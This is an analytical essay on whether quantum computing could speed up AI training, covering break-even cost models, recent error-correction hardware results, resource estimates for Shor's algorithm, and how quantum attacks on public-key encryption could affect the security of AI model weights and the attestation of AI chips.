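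Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that classical models trained on data from a quantum computer can be more powerful than classical computation without such data. The examples act as the kind of hint described by the complexity class P/poly. Such data don't always help, since the discrete logarithm problem stays hard even with correctly labelled examples. Molecules seem more promising, because moving the atoms slightly usually changes the energy only slightly, so a model can interpolate between examples.

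Chemists already train neural networks on calculated energies to avoid repeating slow calculations. Most of these calculations use approximations, and a network trained on them also learns their errors. More accurate energies from a quantum computer would help most for molecules whose electrons interact strongly, where the usual approximations are least reliable. They would add little for the many molecules that classical methods already describe well.

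The time needed to generate labels would seriously limit their number. If each quantum simulation took an hour, a thousand would take six weeks on one machine, and a million would take 114 years. A practical approach would probably be to train a network first on classical calculations that need little compute, then correct it with a small number of quantum simulations, chosen where the classical results are most doubtful.

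Using a quantum model as the learner is a separate choice, and there is less reason to make it. *Band gap engineering in Al, Cu, N and Al/Cu Co-doped ZnO* compared models that predict the band gap of zinc oxide films, a property that determines which light they absorb. The average error was 0.091 electronvolts for a variational quantum model and 0.082 for gradient boosting, a standard classical method. The films are quantum systems, but the models received ordinary numbers as data.

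I find this indirect link between quantum learning and AI capabilities the most plausible. It would mainly benefit specialised models in chemistry and materials science. A language model could use these as tools, but data from simulated molecules would do little to improve its general reasoning or command of language.

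## What a quantum speedup would cost in AI training

Proofs of quantum speedup compare numbers of steps, but each step takes much longer and costs much more on a quantum computer than on a classical chip. A speedup therefore helps only on problems large enough for the saving in steps to outweigh the slower, more expensive steps. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, worked out how large the problems would have to be for the main stages of building a neural network. They estimate that classical hardware performs about 10¹³ times as many operations as a quantum computer for the same money and time. They conclude that without a breakthrough, quantum computers won't have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two. The 10¹³ figure is rough, but most of the conclusion would hold even if it were a thousand times too high.

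### The break-even model

The calculation uses a model from *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023). A quantum computer has a "quantum economic advantage" on a problem if it solves the problem faster than a classical computer of similar price. The quantum computer needs enough logical qubits to run the algorithm, and the problem must be large enough for the quantum algorithm's efficiency to make up for the computer's slower operations.

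If the classical algorithm takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n and the quantum one takes g(n), the break-even size is where f(n) = C × g(n). C is the overhead factor, the number of classical operations that cost as much as one quantum operation. Choi and colleagues took C to be about a million. A search through n items takes about n steps classically and √n with Grover's algorithm, so it breaks even at n = 10¹². A human genome has only a few billion letters, so a search would have to cover hundreds of genomes before Grover's algorithm had an advantage. The data would also have to be loaded beforehand, because loading them takes n steps.

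Gundlach and colleagues add a time limit of one month for a single subroutine and about a year for a whole training run.

### Where the factor of 10¹³ comes from

The overhead factor for superconducting quantum computers is the product of three ratios:

- 10³ for speed, because a quantum gate takes about a thousand times as long as a classical arithmetic operation.
- 10² for error correction, which needs about a hundred physical operations for each logical one.
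- 10⁸ for parallelism per dollar, because a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most AI models, does a huge number of operations at once.

Rental prices give the same total. IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit processor, and such machines perform about two million operations per second. Dividing by 100 for error correction leaves about 10⁴ operations per dollar, and operating on many qubits at once raises this to about 10⁵. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations.

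Choi and colleagues' price comparison gave a ratio of only 10⁸ after error correction. Most of the difference arises because they priced a general-purpose processor at 10¹⁴ operations per dollar, while the GPU is 10,000 times cheaper per operation. The remaining factor of ten comes mainly from their using a 127-qubit machine.

Some of these choices make quantum computers look too expensive. The rental price of a rare prototype is a poor guide to the price of a mature product, and the calculation assumes GPUs run at peak speed, which they don't reach in real training runs. Other choices make quantum computers look too cheap. The calculation includes the slowdown from error correction but not the extra qubits, although a logical qubit may need a thousand physical ones. It also treats one quantum gate as equal to one arithmetic operation, but a 16-bit multiplication takes well over a hundred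 logic gates.

The factor for parallelism is the largest and depends most on the task. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users specify how much of a classical computation can run in parallel. If none of it could, the overhead would fall to about 10⁵. But neural networks consist mostly of matrix arithmetic, which GPUs can divide among thousands of small processors, so most of the parallelism factor applies to neural networks.

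### Break-even sizes

This table gives the break-even size for four kinds of speedup. The middle column assumes the overhead falls a thousandfold, and the last uses Choi and colleagues' original figure. All entries leave out constant factors in the algorithms.

| Steps, classical → quantum | Overhead 10¹³ | Overhead 10¹⁰ | Overhead 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n → √n | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | 10¹² |
| n³ → n² | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
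| n → n^(1/4) | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹³ | 10⁸ |
| n → log₂ n | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁷ |

A quadratic speedup breaks even at 10²⁶ items because 10¹³ × √10²⁶ = 10²⁶. The search would then cost about $100 million on either kind of machine. At 20,000 logical steps per second, the quantum computer would need about 16 years, far longer than the one-month limit.

The second row applies to multiplying two n × n matrices. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, and its matrices are about 16,000 wide. At that width, a quantum method would need 16,000 times fewer steps, but each step would cost 10¹³ times as much, making the multiplication about 600 million times more expensive. A matrix wide enough to break even would have 10²⁶ entries.

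The third row corresponds to the quartic gap that Chakrabarti and colleagues proved for some linear algebra problems. This larger polynomial speedup lowers the break-even from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷.

If the overhead fell a thousandfold, quadratic speedups would still be hopeless, but exponential ones would look much better. An exponential speedup would break even at four hundred billion items, fewer than the roughly ten trillion tokens in a large training set. However, ordinary data would also need a QRAM, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that its errors could limit some algorithms to around a trillion (2⁴⁰) items. Every break-even size in the 10¹³ column is above that limit.

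### Clustering, hyperparameters and actions

Developers often clean training data by clustering, which groups similar items so that duplicates and unhelpful examples are easy to find. The usual method, k-means, takes about ndk steps for n items with d features and k clusters. A quantum version called q-means takes about k²d + k^2.5 steps, regardless of n. It needs QRAM and data that fall into tight, well-separated groups.

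Gundlach and colleagues consider this promising if both conditions hold. They simplify the comparison to n steps against log n steps, which gives the break-even of 5 × 10¹⁴ items in the table. The full formulas are less favorable. When items have many features, the speedup is about n/k, where k is the number of clusters, so sorting data into 1,000 clusters would break even at about 10¹⁶ items. Ten trillion tokens divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each make only 10¹⁰ documents.

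Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Trying N combinations takes N training runs, and a version of Grover's search could find the best combination in about √N runs. This works only if the same settings always give the same result, but ordinary training involves randomness. The quantum computer would also have to run the training itself, probably on a small sample of the data. And a blind quantum search of N² combinations would have to beat a smarter classical search of N. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the quantum search would break even at 10²⁴ combinations, while the largest search they found in the deep learning literature had several hundred.

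In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It often has to pick the best of many possible actions. Grover's search offers a quadratic speedup for this too, but the speedup outweighs the overhead only above about 10²⁰ actions. The board game Go has at most 361 places to put a stone. Grover's search would reduce 361 checks to about 15, a 24-fold saving that is far too small to offset a ten-trillion-fold overhead.

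### Matrix multiplication and attention

Matrix multiplication is the obvious target for a speedup. For n × n matrices, the quantum method in the comparison takes about n²/ε steps, where ε is the allowed error, while the schoolbook method takes n³ steps and is exact. The break-even width of 10¹³ comes from treating ε as a constant and leaving it out.

This comparison overstates the quantum advantage, because classical computers can also save time by accepting errors. *Randomized and quantum approximate matrix multiplication* (Apers, Cornelissen and Wang, 2025) gives running times for both. The error allowed in each entry of the product is a fraction ε of the largest value that entry could have, given the lengths of the row and column that produce it. Classical randomized methods need about n²/ε² steps to reach this accuracy, and quantum methods need about n²/ε. At an error of 1%, the quantum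 method needs about 100 times fewer steps, however large the matrices are.

Demanding more accuracy widens this gap until the exact n³ method becomes the best classical choice. These formulas limit the quantum saving to √n, which is about 130 for a matrix 16,000 wide. That limit raises the break-even width from 10¹³ to 10²⁶.

In October 2026 an OpenAI system found a classical algorithm that in theory multiplies matrices in about n^(9/4) steps. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains how it works. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a month later OpenAI released a preprint arguing that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent, with a proof that computers have only partly checked. An n² quantum method would break even with this algorithm only at a width of 10⁵².

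That number matters little in practice, because algorithms of this kind tend to beat the schoolbook method only on enormous matrices. If the proof of the lower bound holds, it rules out the near-n² classical method for exact products that many mathematicians had expected. But the quantum method is approximate, and Apers and colleagues show that any exponent below 2.5 lets approximate classical methods scale better with accuracy than quantum ones.

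*Reducing the Complexity of Matrix Multiplication by Quantum Computing* (Yao, Huang et al., 2026) gives a far more optimistic estimate. Its method uses about n² log n gates and no QRAM. The paper estimates that the method overtakes the best classical algorithm then known at a width of about 1,000, or about 10⁹ with measurement included. But it counts each quantum gate as one classical multiplication, so the estimate omits the overhead factor.

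Readout is also a bigger problem than the researchers' estimate suggests. The product has n² entries, and each measurement returns a typical entry with probability about 1/n². Seeing them all takes at least n² runs of n² gates each, or n⁴ gates in total, compared with n³ operations for the schoolbook method. In their noiseless simulations, errors reached about 10% on matrices only 64 wide. They suggest skipping the readout by passing the quantum state straight to the next layer, but quantum gates can't directly apply the nonlinear functions between layers.

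Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with every other token, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. If each of N tokens has a significant connection to at most k others, a quantum algorithm can reduce the work from about N²d to N^1.5 k^0.5 d, where d is the length of the vectors being compared. For a million tokens with 100 connections each, this reduces the work by a factor of 100. The quantum algorithm would need 10²⁶ × k tokens to break even with a classical one.

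Quantum computing offers a larger speedup for multiplying a matrix by a single vector, from n² steps to about n, if the matrix meets the conditions for the HHL algorithm. But AI developers usually process many vectors in one batch, which lets GPUs use more efficient matrix operations.

### Training a whole network

Some proposals speed up training as a whole instead of one operation within it. A 2019 proposal uses a quantum computer to estimate the inner products inside a network. Its saving depends on the number of connections per neuron, which is about 16,000 in the largest Llama 3 model. Gundlach and colleagues judge this too small to overcome the overhead. By the formula they quote, the number of quantum steps also grows faster than the number of classical steps as training goes on. Even before the overhead is counted, the quantum method takes more steps once the number of examples times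 the number of iterations exceeds about 270 million.

Another proposal applies to very wide networks, whose behaviour a kernel method can approximate. The algorithm's running time grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples. It needs QRAM, and it must also meet the conditions for HHL, which its designers checked on images of handwritten digits. It produces predictions but no weights, so nobody could run the trained network on an ordinary computer.

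Junyu Liu and others published the boldest proposal in 2024, claiming that training time would grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Their method turns training into a system of linear equations. Suppose each training step replaces a weight w with w − 0.1w². Treating w² as a separate variable v makes this rule linear, but v needs its own rule, which involves w³ and w⁴. The method keeps adding variables for higher powers, stops at some power, and combines many training steps into one huge linear system for HHL to solve.

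*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko et al., 2026) estimates when quantum-enhanced training would become faster than classical training over 100 steps, assuming that only 100 of the trained weights are nonzero. The quantum equation solver alone is faster than the classical one above about 1,000 weights, but at that size it needs about 30 years. Including the time to read out the weights raises the crossover to a million weights and 10¹⁹ seconds, about 20 times the age of the universe. The full quantum method is faster than ordinary training only above about 10²¹ weights.

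The main obstacle at that point is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. A classical computer has to calculate it before the quantum computer can start, and that takes time proportional to the number of weights. For a run of 100 steps, ordinary training computes 100 gradients while the quantum method computes one, so training would be at most about 100 times faster even if the quantum computer took no time.

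That saving also has severe restrictions. The quantum method returns only 100 of the network's weights, while ordinary training returns all of them. The error bounds require the loss, the measure of the network's mistakes, to curve upwards in every direction, which is unnatural for a neural network. Wolf and colleagues assume this condition and did not test whether the resulting networks would work equally well.

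Their crossover could move a long way in either direction. They assume a classical computer that does only 10⁹ operations per second, and replacing it with a modern GPU would raise the crossover about a millionfold. They also use an older quantum solver because nobody has published a comparable hardware estimate for the newer one. Judging by the formulas, the newer solver might take several hundred thousand times fewer steps, before constant factors, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

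### Cheaper hardware and better algorithms

Photonic quantum computers, which compute with light, might run gates much faster than superconducting ones. Gundlach and colleagues say their conclusion about matrix multiplication could change if such machines and QRAM both became practical. But gate speed accounts for only a factor of 1,000 in the 10¹³ overhead. If a photonic machine matched the speed of a classical chip and nothing else changed, the overhead would still be 10¹⁰.

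Progress in GPUs may stall in the 2030s, which would give quantum computers time to catch up. If GPUs stopped improving today and quantum operations per dollar doubled every year, quantum matrix multiplication at today's widths would break even in about 29 years, even against the n³ method. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity tests, dense matrix multiplication almost always broke even after 2050, and only faster improvement in gate speeds made much difference.

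New algorithms could do more than cheaper hardware to make quantum computing worthwhile for AI training. A cost model can show that a known algorithm won't be worthwhile under stated assumptions, but it can't rule out an undiscovered algorithm that would be. It is also of little use for variational circuits, whose running time generally has no known formula. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that working quantum computers would let researchers test ideas quickly, much as GPUs did for deep learning.

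Quantum computers might provide a useful speedup by shrinking the classical part of a calculation. *A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM* (2025) considers a sparse matrix with a trillion rows that depends on only a million stored numbers. Multiplying it by a vector takes at least a trillion classical operations. A quantum method might need about a million classical operations to prepare the data, plus a small number of quantum ones. The overhead factor would apply only to the quantum operations, so even a quadratic saving could be worthwhile. Nobody has yet found a concrete application in which this works from start to finish.

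Some comparisons make quantum computers look better by using a weak classical baseline. *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (2026) estimates that a quantum processor would use less energy than a GPU above about 34 qubits. But the GPU was simulating the same quantum circuit, which gets exponentially harder as qubits are added. A developer fine-tuning a model would use an ordinary classical layer instead.

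Price matters even in chemistry, where quantum computers have much larger speedups and could produce training data for specialised AI models. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compares quantum and classical computers on seven molecular systems. The quantum computer's estimated running time was always shorter than the total classical processor time, but classical processors can share the work. For one ruthenium catalyst, the quantum computer would take a day and the classical calculation took 6.2 processor-days, so seven ordinary processor cores could match it if they split the work perfectly. At $7,000 an hour for the quantum computer, a price the researchers call optimistic, classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven systems. The exception was FeMoco, a metal cluster in a nitrogen-fixing enzyme, for which the cheaper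 option depended on the classical method and on how the researchers extrapolated its cost.

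## The state of quantum hardware and forecasts of useful machines

The cost comparisons for AI training assume a large error-corrected quantum computer, which nobody has built. The largest machines that can compute have a few hundred physical qubits. But progress has been fast. In October 2026 the company Quantinuum reported a logical qubit that failed about five times in a million rounds of error correction. Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break common encryption have fallen from 20 million to tens of thousands.

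### Thresholds and code distance

The simplest error-correcting code stores three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. A quantum code can't use copies, so it repeatedly measures a set of checks, each comparing a few of the entangled physical qubits. The pattern of results, called the syndrome, helps identify which errors have occurred.

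A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical state without triggering any check. A distance-3 code can correct any one error, and a distance-7 code can correct any three. Increasing the distance takes more qubits, which bring more errors, so it makes logical errors rarer if the physical error rate p is below a threshold pₜ and more common if p is above it. Below the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/pₜ)^((d+1)/2). If p is a tenth of the threshold, adding two to the distance makes logical errors ten times rarer.

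The ratio pₜ/p, written Λ, is often a better guide to a machine's prospects than its number of qubits. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives a Λ of 2.14 for Google's 105-qubit superconducting chip, Willow. Google used the surface code, in which qubits sit on a flat grid and each check involves only neighbours. At distance 7, the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Google stored the logical qubit but ran no logical gates on it, and worked out the errors afterwards.

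### Quantinuum's Helios

Quantinuum's Helios computer has 98 qubits, each a trapped barium ion, and can move the ions so that any two can interact. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of color codes, relatives of the surface code that make some logical gates easier. The error rate per round was 0.055% at distance 3, 0.0038% at distance 5 and 0.0005% at distance 7, which gives a Λ of about 12.

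A high Λ greatly reduces the number of qubits needed. If Λ stayed at 12, a color code could reach one error per trillion rounds at distance 21, using 661 physical qubits per logical qubit. To reach the same error rate, a surface code with Google's Λ, starting from about one error per thousand rounds at distance 7, would need distance 63 and nearly 8,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

The 0.0005% figure comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. It applies to one logical qubit, stored in 73 physical ones. A press release republished by Thailand Business News as *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x* describes it as "five errors in a million operations", but the experiment only stored the logical qubit. For logical two-qubit gates, the best error rate was 0.007% at distance 5, about 14 times lower than without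 encoding. Testing gates at distance 7 would take more qubits than Helios has.

Lavasani and colleagues tested only Clifford gates, a restricted and easier set. Classical computers can efficiently simulate circuits made only of these gates. A general quantum computation also needs other gates, such as the T gate, and most designs perform these by preparing special "magic states" and using them up. Lavasani and colleagues list reliably preparing magic states in color codes as a remaining step.

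### Decoding and the use of AI

A classical computer has to infer from each syndrome which errors occurred, a task called decoding. According to *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a new syndrome arrives about every microsecond on superconducting machines and every few milliseconds on those that use ions or atoms. Decoding has to be accurate and fast enough to keep up with the syndromes. Before some gates, the quantum computer must wait for the decoder's answer, and syndromes keep arriving during the wait. If decoding takes twice as long as producing the syndromes, each wait is about twice as long as the one before. If the first wait were two microseconds, the thirtieth would be about 18 minutes.

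Neural networks are good at this kind of pattern recognition. Lavasani and colleagues trained two networks on simulated Helios data, including a small transformer that treats each round's syndrome as a token. At distance 7, the transformer took 0.35 milliseconds per round on an Nvidia H100 GPU, which is fast enough for Helios. It was somewhat less accurate than the best conventional decoder, which is generally too slow for real-time use. At distance 5, the transformer failed 29 times in 21,600 runs, compared with 17 times for the conventional decoder.

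Fast decoding does not require AI. Another conventional decoder also kept up with Helios's syndromes and was practically as accurate as the best one. At 0.35 milliseconds per round, decoding would be several hundred times too slow for a superconducting machine. Lavasani and colleagues suggest using a neural network for the easy syndromes and a conventional algorithm for the rest.

The Helios record used decoding done after the run, but in December 2026 Quantinuum announced a computation guided by decoding on GPUs as it ran. Rehman (2026), in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, reports that the computation included seven decisions that depended on the decoder, giving 128 possible paths. One of its two error-correcting codes encodes eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. In a separate test, decoding cut the error rate per layer of operations from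 10.79% to 0.719%. At the lower rate, about half of all runs would contain an error after 100 layers.

GPUs are convenient for decoding because engineers can change the decoder without building new hardware. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) uses them to switch between conventional and AI decoders. Hoefler and Troyer (2026), in *Quantum computers will not be that different*, argue that large machines should instead decode on specialised chips close to the qubits, as high-speed network equipment does. They also expect AI to write most quantum software eventually. AI is already useful in quantum computing, but so far it has made existing methods faster and less resource-intensive, and error correction was possible without it.

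### Advantage claims and classical simulation

Companies have also tried to show that today's quantum machines can do something classical computers can't. The usual task is to run a complicated circuit and sample from its outputs. The task has no direct use, and a claim to have beaten classical computers can be overturned if someone finds a better way to simulate the circuit.

In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced such an experiment with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, which took about 15 minutes. IBM's research director, Jay Gambetta, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era" (Davison, 2026, *Researchers achieve quantum advantage*). In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan simulated the experiment in 37 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs (2026, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*). Renting the GPUs for those roughly 159 GPU-hours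 would cost a few hundred dollars. The simulation needed far less memory than IBM had estimated because IBM had arranged the qubits in an open line.

IBM then joined the ends of the line into a ring. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised experiment, which has 64 logical qubits, 76 physical qubits and 314 T gates. Manabe and colleagues, now co-authors, found that their exact methods could not practically simulate it. This claim still holds, but only for the simulation methods that people have tried.

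The method for verifying the result may be the more lasting contribution. The researchers first ran a circuit of Clifford gates, whose accuracy they could measure, and then added T gates where they would not disturb the error checks. The checks gave nearly the same results before and after, so the researchers concluded that the final state had a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be a perfect match to the intended state. This conclusion relies on some assumptions about the hardware's noise and on discarding every run with a detected error, which left about one run in 2,600. Larger circuits would leave even fewer, so discarding runs can't replace error correction.

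A second claim, from September 2026, rests on a much weaker signal. The software company BlueQubit used 61 qubits of an IBM processor to draw a million samples in 19 seconds. IT之家's *IBM量子处理器仅用19秒完成百万次采样，挑战超级计算机110年任务* (2026) reports an estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need 110 years, but the estimate assumes one simulation method. The fidelity was about 0.23%, roughly as if one sample in 430 came from the intended circuit and the rest were noise.

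### Estimates for Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm is the standard benchmark for large quantum computers because the problems it solves are precise and the answers are easy to check. Most estimates are for factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would break the common encryption scheme RSA-2048, or for computing a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Many digital signatures rely on the elliptic-curve problem, which takes fewer quantum operations to solve.

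In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to just under a million qubits and less than a week, with the same physical error rate of 0.1%. The reduction came from more efficient arithmetic and magic-state production, and from denser storage of idle logical qubits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could solve the elliptic-curve problem in minutes. They withheld their circuits for security reasons and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist.

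Better codes account for the next large reduction. The surface code uses a separate patch of physical qubits for each logical one. In a high-rate code, checks can connect distant qubits, so many logical qubits share the same physical ones. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, at a distance of up to 24. Surface codes of distance 24 would need about 850,000 physical qubits to store the same number of logical qubits, or 161 times as many. Neither figure includes the extra qubits that measure the checks.

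High-rate codes suit neutral atoms, which lasers can hold and move, but are a poor fit for flat chips with fixed wiring. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but without computing on them. The largest fault-tolerant experiments with neutral atoms have used up to about 500 atoms. Cain and colleagues also assume that a round of error correction takes one millisecond, while a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round.

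With 26,000 atoms, the elliptic-curve problem would take about ten days. The smallest designs, with about 10,000 atoms, would take up to a hundred times as long, or nearly three years. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, are more cautious about high-rate codes. They say these codes take 30 to 100 milliseconds to decode, compared with about one millisecond for the surface code. They would use high-rate codes only for memory and surface codes for computation, which raises the total for RSA-2048 to half a million atoms.

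The lowest estimate with a short running time relies on "cat qubits", superconducting circuits made by the company Alice & Bob. These rarely flip between 0 and 1, so the error-correcting code mainly has to handle one other kind of error. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 of them could break RSA-2048 in about three days. But each qubit would have to go about a century on average without flipping, far longer than anyone has measured. If each flipped about once an hour, the estimate would double to 45,000 qubits.

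| Estimate | Problem | Physical qubits | Time | Round of error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | just under 1 million | under a week | 1 microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 atoms | 97 days | 1 millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3 days | 1 microsecond |
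| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes | 1 microsecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Elliptic curve | 29,588 cat qubits | 1 hour | 1 microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve | 26,000 atoms | 10 days | 1 millisecond |

A smaller machine usually takes longer because it can do less at once. In Pappalardo and colleagues' design, breaking RSA-2048 encryption 60 times faster would take 27 times as many qubits. Slower machines also have to be cheaper to compete. Hoefler and Troyer calculate that a million-qubit computer renting for $1,000 an hour could cost about $20 per qubit, including its control electronics. If it ran ten times slower, it could cost only about $2 per qubit.

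These estimates all describe machines that nobody has built, and some come from companies that benefit from optimistic ones. The trend is still informative. Since 2019, better algorithms and error-correcting codes have cut the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 at least twentyfold, with no improvement in the assumed error rate.

### Roadmaps and sceptics

Quantinuum plans to deliver a fault-tolerant computer called Apollo by 2029. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) reports a promise of useful error-corrected computing as early as 2028, but adds that many people in the field expect to wait five to ten years. A fault-tolerant machine might have too few logical qubits to run Shor's algorithm, so a company could meet its target without threatening encryption.

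Scott Aaronson, who has criticised exaggerated claims about quantum computing for many years, writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that hardware progress in 2025 met or exceeded his expectations. This led him to give more weight to the 2028 and 2029 roadmaps of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum, though he still declines to predict a year. He distinguishes companies that are solving the technical problems from those that mainly sell a story to investors. He expects only modest benefits for machine learning, probably after a long wait.

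Preskill was similarly positive about recent progress in his December 2025 talk, but said error rates still had to improve by many orders of magnitude. In the best machines he listed, two-qubit gates failed between about one time in 1,250 and one time in 220. The machine with the most qubits, a 448-atom array, had the highest error rate. However, Preskill is not impartial about neutral-atom machines, since he co-authored Cain and colleagues' estimate and has a position at Oratomic, the company behind it.

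The mathematician Gil Kalai has long doubted that quantum computers can scale up, because of noise. The Helios results count against this view. Λ was high, and errors in one round were noticeably related only to those in neighbouring rounds. Longer-lasting patterns of error would be much harder to correct. But Gidney, who works at Google, warned in a comment on Aaronson's post that present experiments could easily miss a rare problem. Google once found errors, attributed to events such as cosmic rays, that occurred about once in a million rounds of a simple code. Its surface-code experiment would have hidden these errors because it failed about once in a thousand rounds. The Helios record covers only 580,000 rounds, so it could also miss errors that rare.

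Gidney plans to declare victory over the sceptics when a logical Clifford gate fails only once in a trillion uses. He thinks there is a better than 90% chance that at least one group will achieve this before 2030. The best gate error rate on Helios is about 70 million times higher than that target. Nine more increases in code distance would close the gap if each one cut the error rate by a factor (Λ) of 9, the value measured for gates. The hard part is building a machine with enough qubits while keeping Λ that high.

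### Required machines and the pace of AI

The table compares the machines needed for four uses with the closest existing hardware. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it uses up magic states, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines the running time. The oracle sketching row uses the earlier example with a billion items and 100 queries.

| Use | Machine needed | Closest existing hardware |
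|---|---|---|
| Breaking 256-bit elliptic curves | 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates | One color-code qubit stored with 0.0005% error per round |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | About 1,330 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates, with error rates below 10⁻¹³ | Logical two-qubit Clifford gates with 0.007% error |
| Oracle sketching | Fewer than 60 logical qubits, kept free of errors while 10¹⁴ records arrive | Short computations on a few logical qubits |
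| Speeding up AI training | Trillions of items in QRAM and a far lower overhead factor, or a new algorithm | No large QRAM |

Oracle sketching needs the fewest logical qubits, so an early fault-tolerant machine might have enough, but speed would be the problem. The earlier estimate of three years assumed the machine would process one record per microsecond. At one per millisecond, a typical pace for machines that use atoms or ions, the run would take more than 3,000 years.

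A quantum computer could plausibly break encryption in the early 2030s if the roadmaps slip only slightly. But in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, quantum computers almost never became worthwhile before 2050 for the dense matrix multiplication used in AI training.

AI is changing much faster than quantum hardware. Within two months in late 2026, AI systems proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found a new matrix multiplication algorithm. Even a quantum computer delivered on schedule in 2029 would therefore arrive in a very different field, and classical algorithms might already be doing some of the work planned for it.

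## Encryption, quantum attacks and the security of AI systems

Quantum computers could affect AI by breaking encryption, even if they never train a neural network. AI developers rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and Shor's algorithm would break much of it. Replacements exist that run on ordinary computers, but in late 2026 AI systems found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind the main ones. The AI systems also found weaknesses in encryption already in use, and the details remain secret.

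### What public-key cryptography protects

In public-key cryptography, each party has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may see. Two computers that have never been in contact can use each other's public keys to agree on a secret number, which is called key exchange. The owner of a private key can also use it to attach a digital signature to a file. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the owner can produce it.

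When an AI company copies a model's weights between data centres, the two data centres typically run a key exchange to agree on a secret key, then use it to encrypt the weights, usually with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and one short key exchange can protect all of it. Digital signatures protect software by letting a server refuse any update that the developer hasn't signed. A developer can also sign the logs of what a model did, so that an auditor can detect later changes.

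Some chips carry a private key, which they use at startup to sign a short fingerprint of the software they have loaded. An inspector elsewhere can then check which program the machine is running. This is called attestation, and oversight of a distant data centre could depend on it. Someone who worked out a chip's private key could sign the fingerprint of an approved program while running a different one. With the manufacturer's key, which is used to certify every chip, they could forge attestations for chips that don't exist.

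### Shor, Grover and recorded data

Most public-key cryptography relies on factoring (RSA) or on discrete logarithms, usually on an elliptic curve. With an elliptic curve, the private key is a number k, and the public key is the point you reach by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. Shor's algorithm recovers k from the public key. Longer keys help very little. Lengthening an RSA key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits raises the number of logical qubits an attacker needs by less than half, according to figures in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026).

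AES has no hidden period for Shor's algorithm to find, so a quantum attacker has to search for the key with Grover's algorithm. For AES-128, this takes about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps, each a complete AES encryption on logical qubits. Even at an unrealistically fast one microsecond per step, the search would take about 585,000 years. A million quantum computers sharing the search would finish only about a thousand times sooner. Doubling the key length from 128 to 256 bits squares the number of steps. Hash functions, which produce the fingerprints used in signatures and attestation, are similarly safe.

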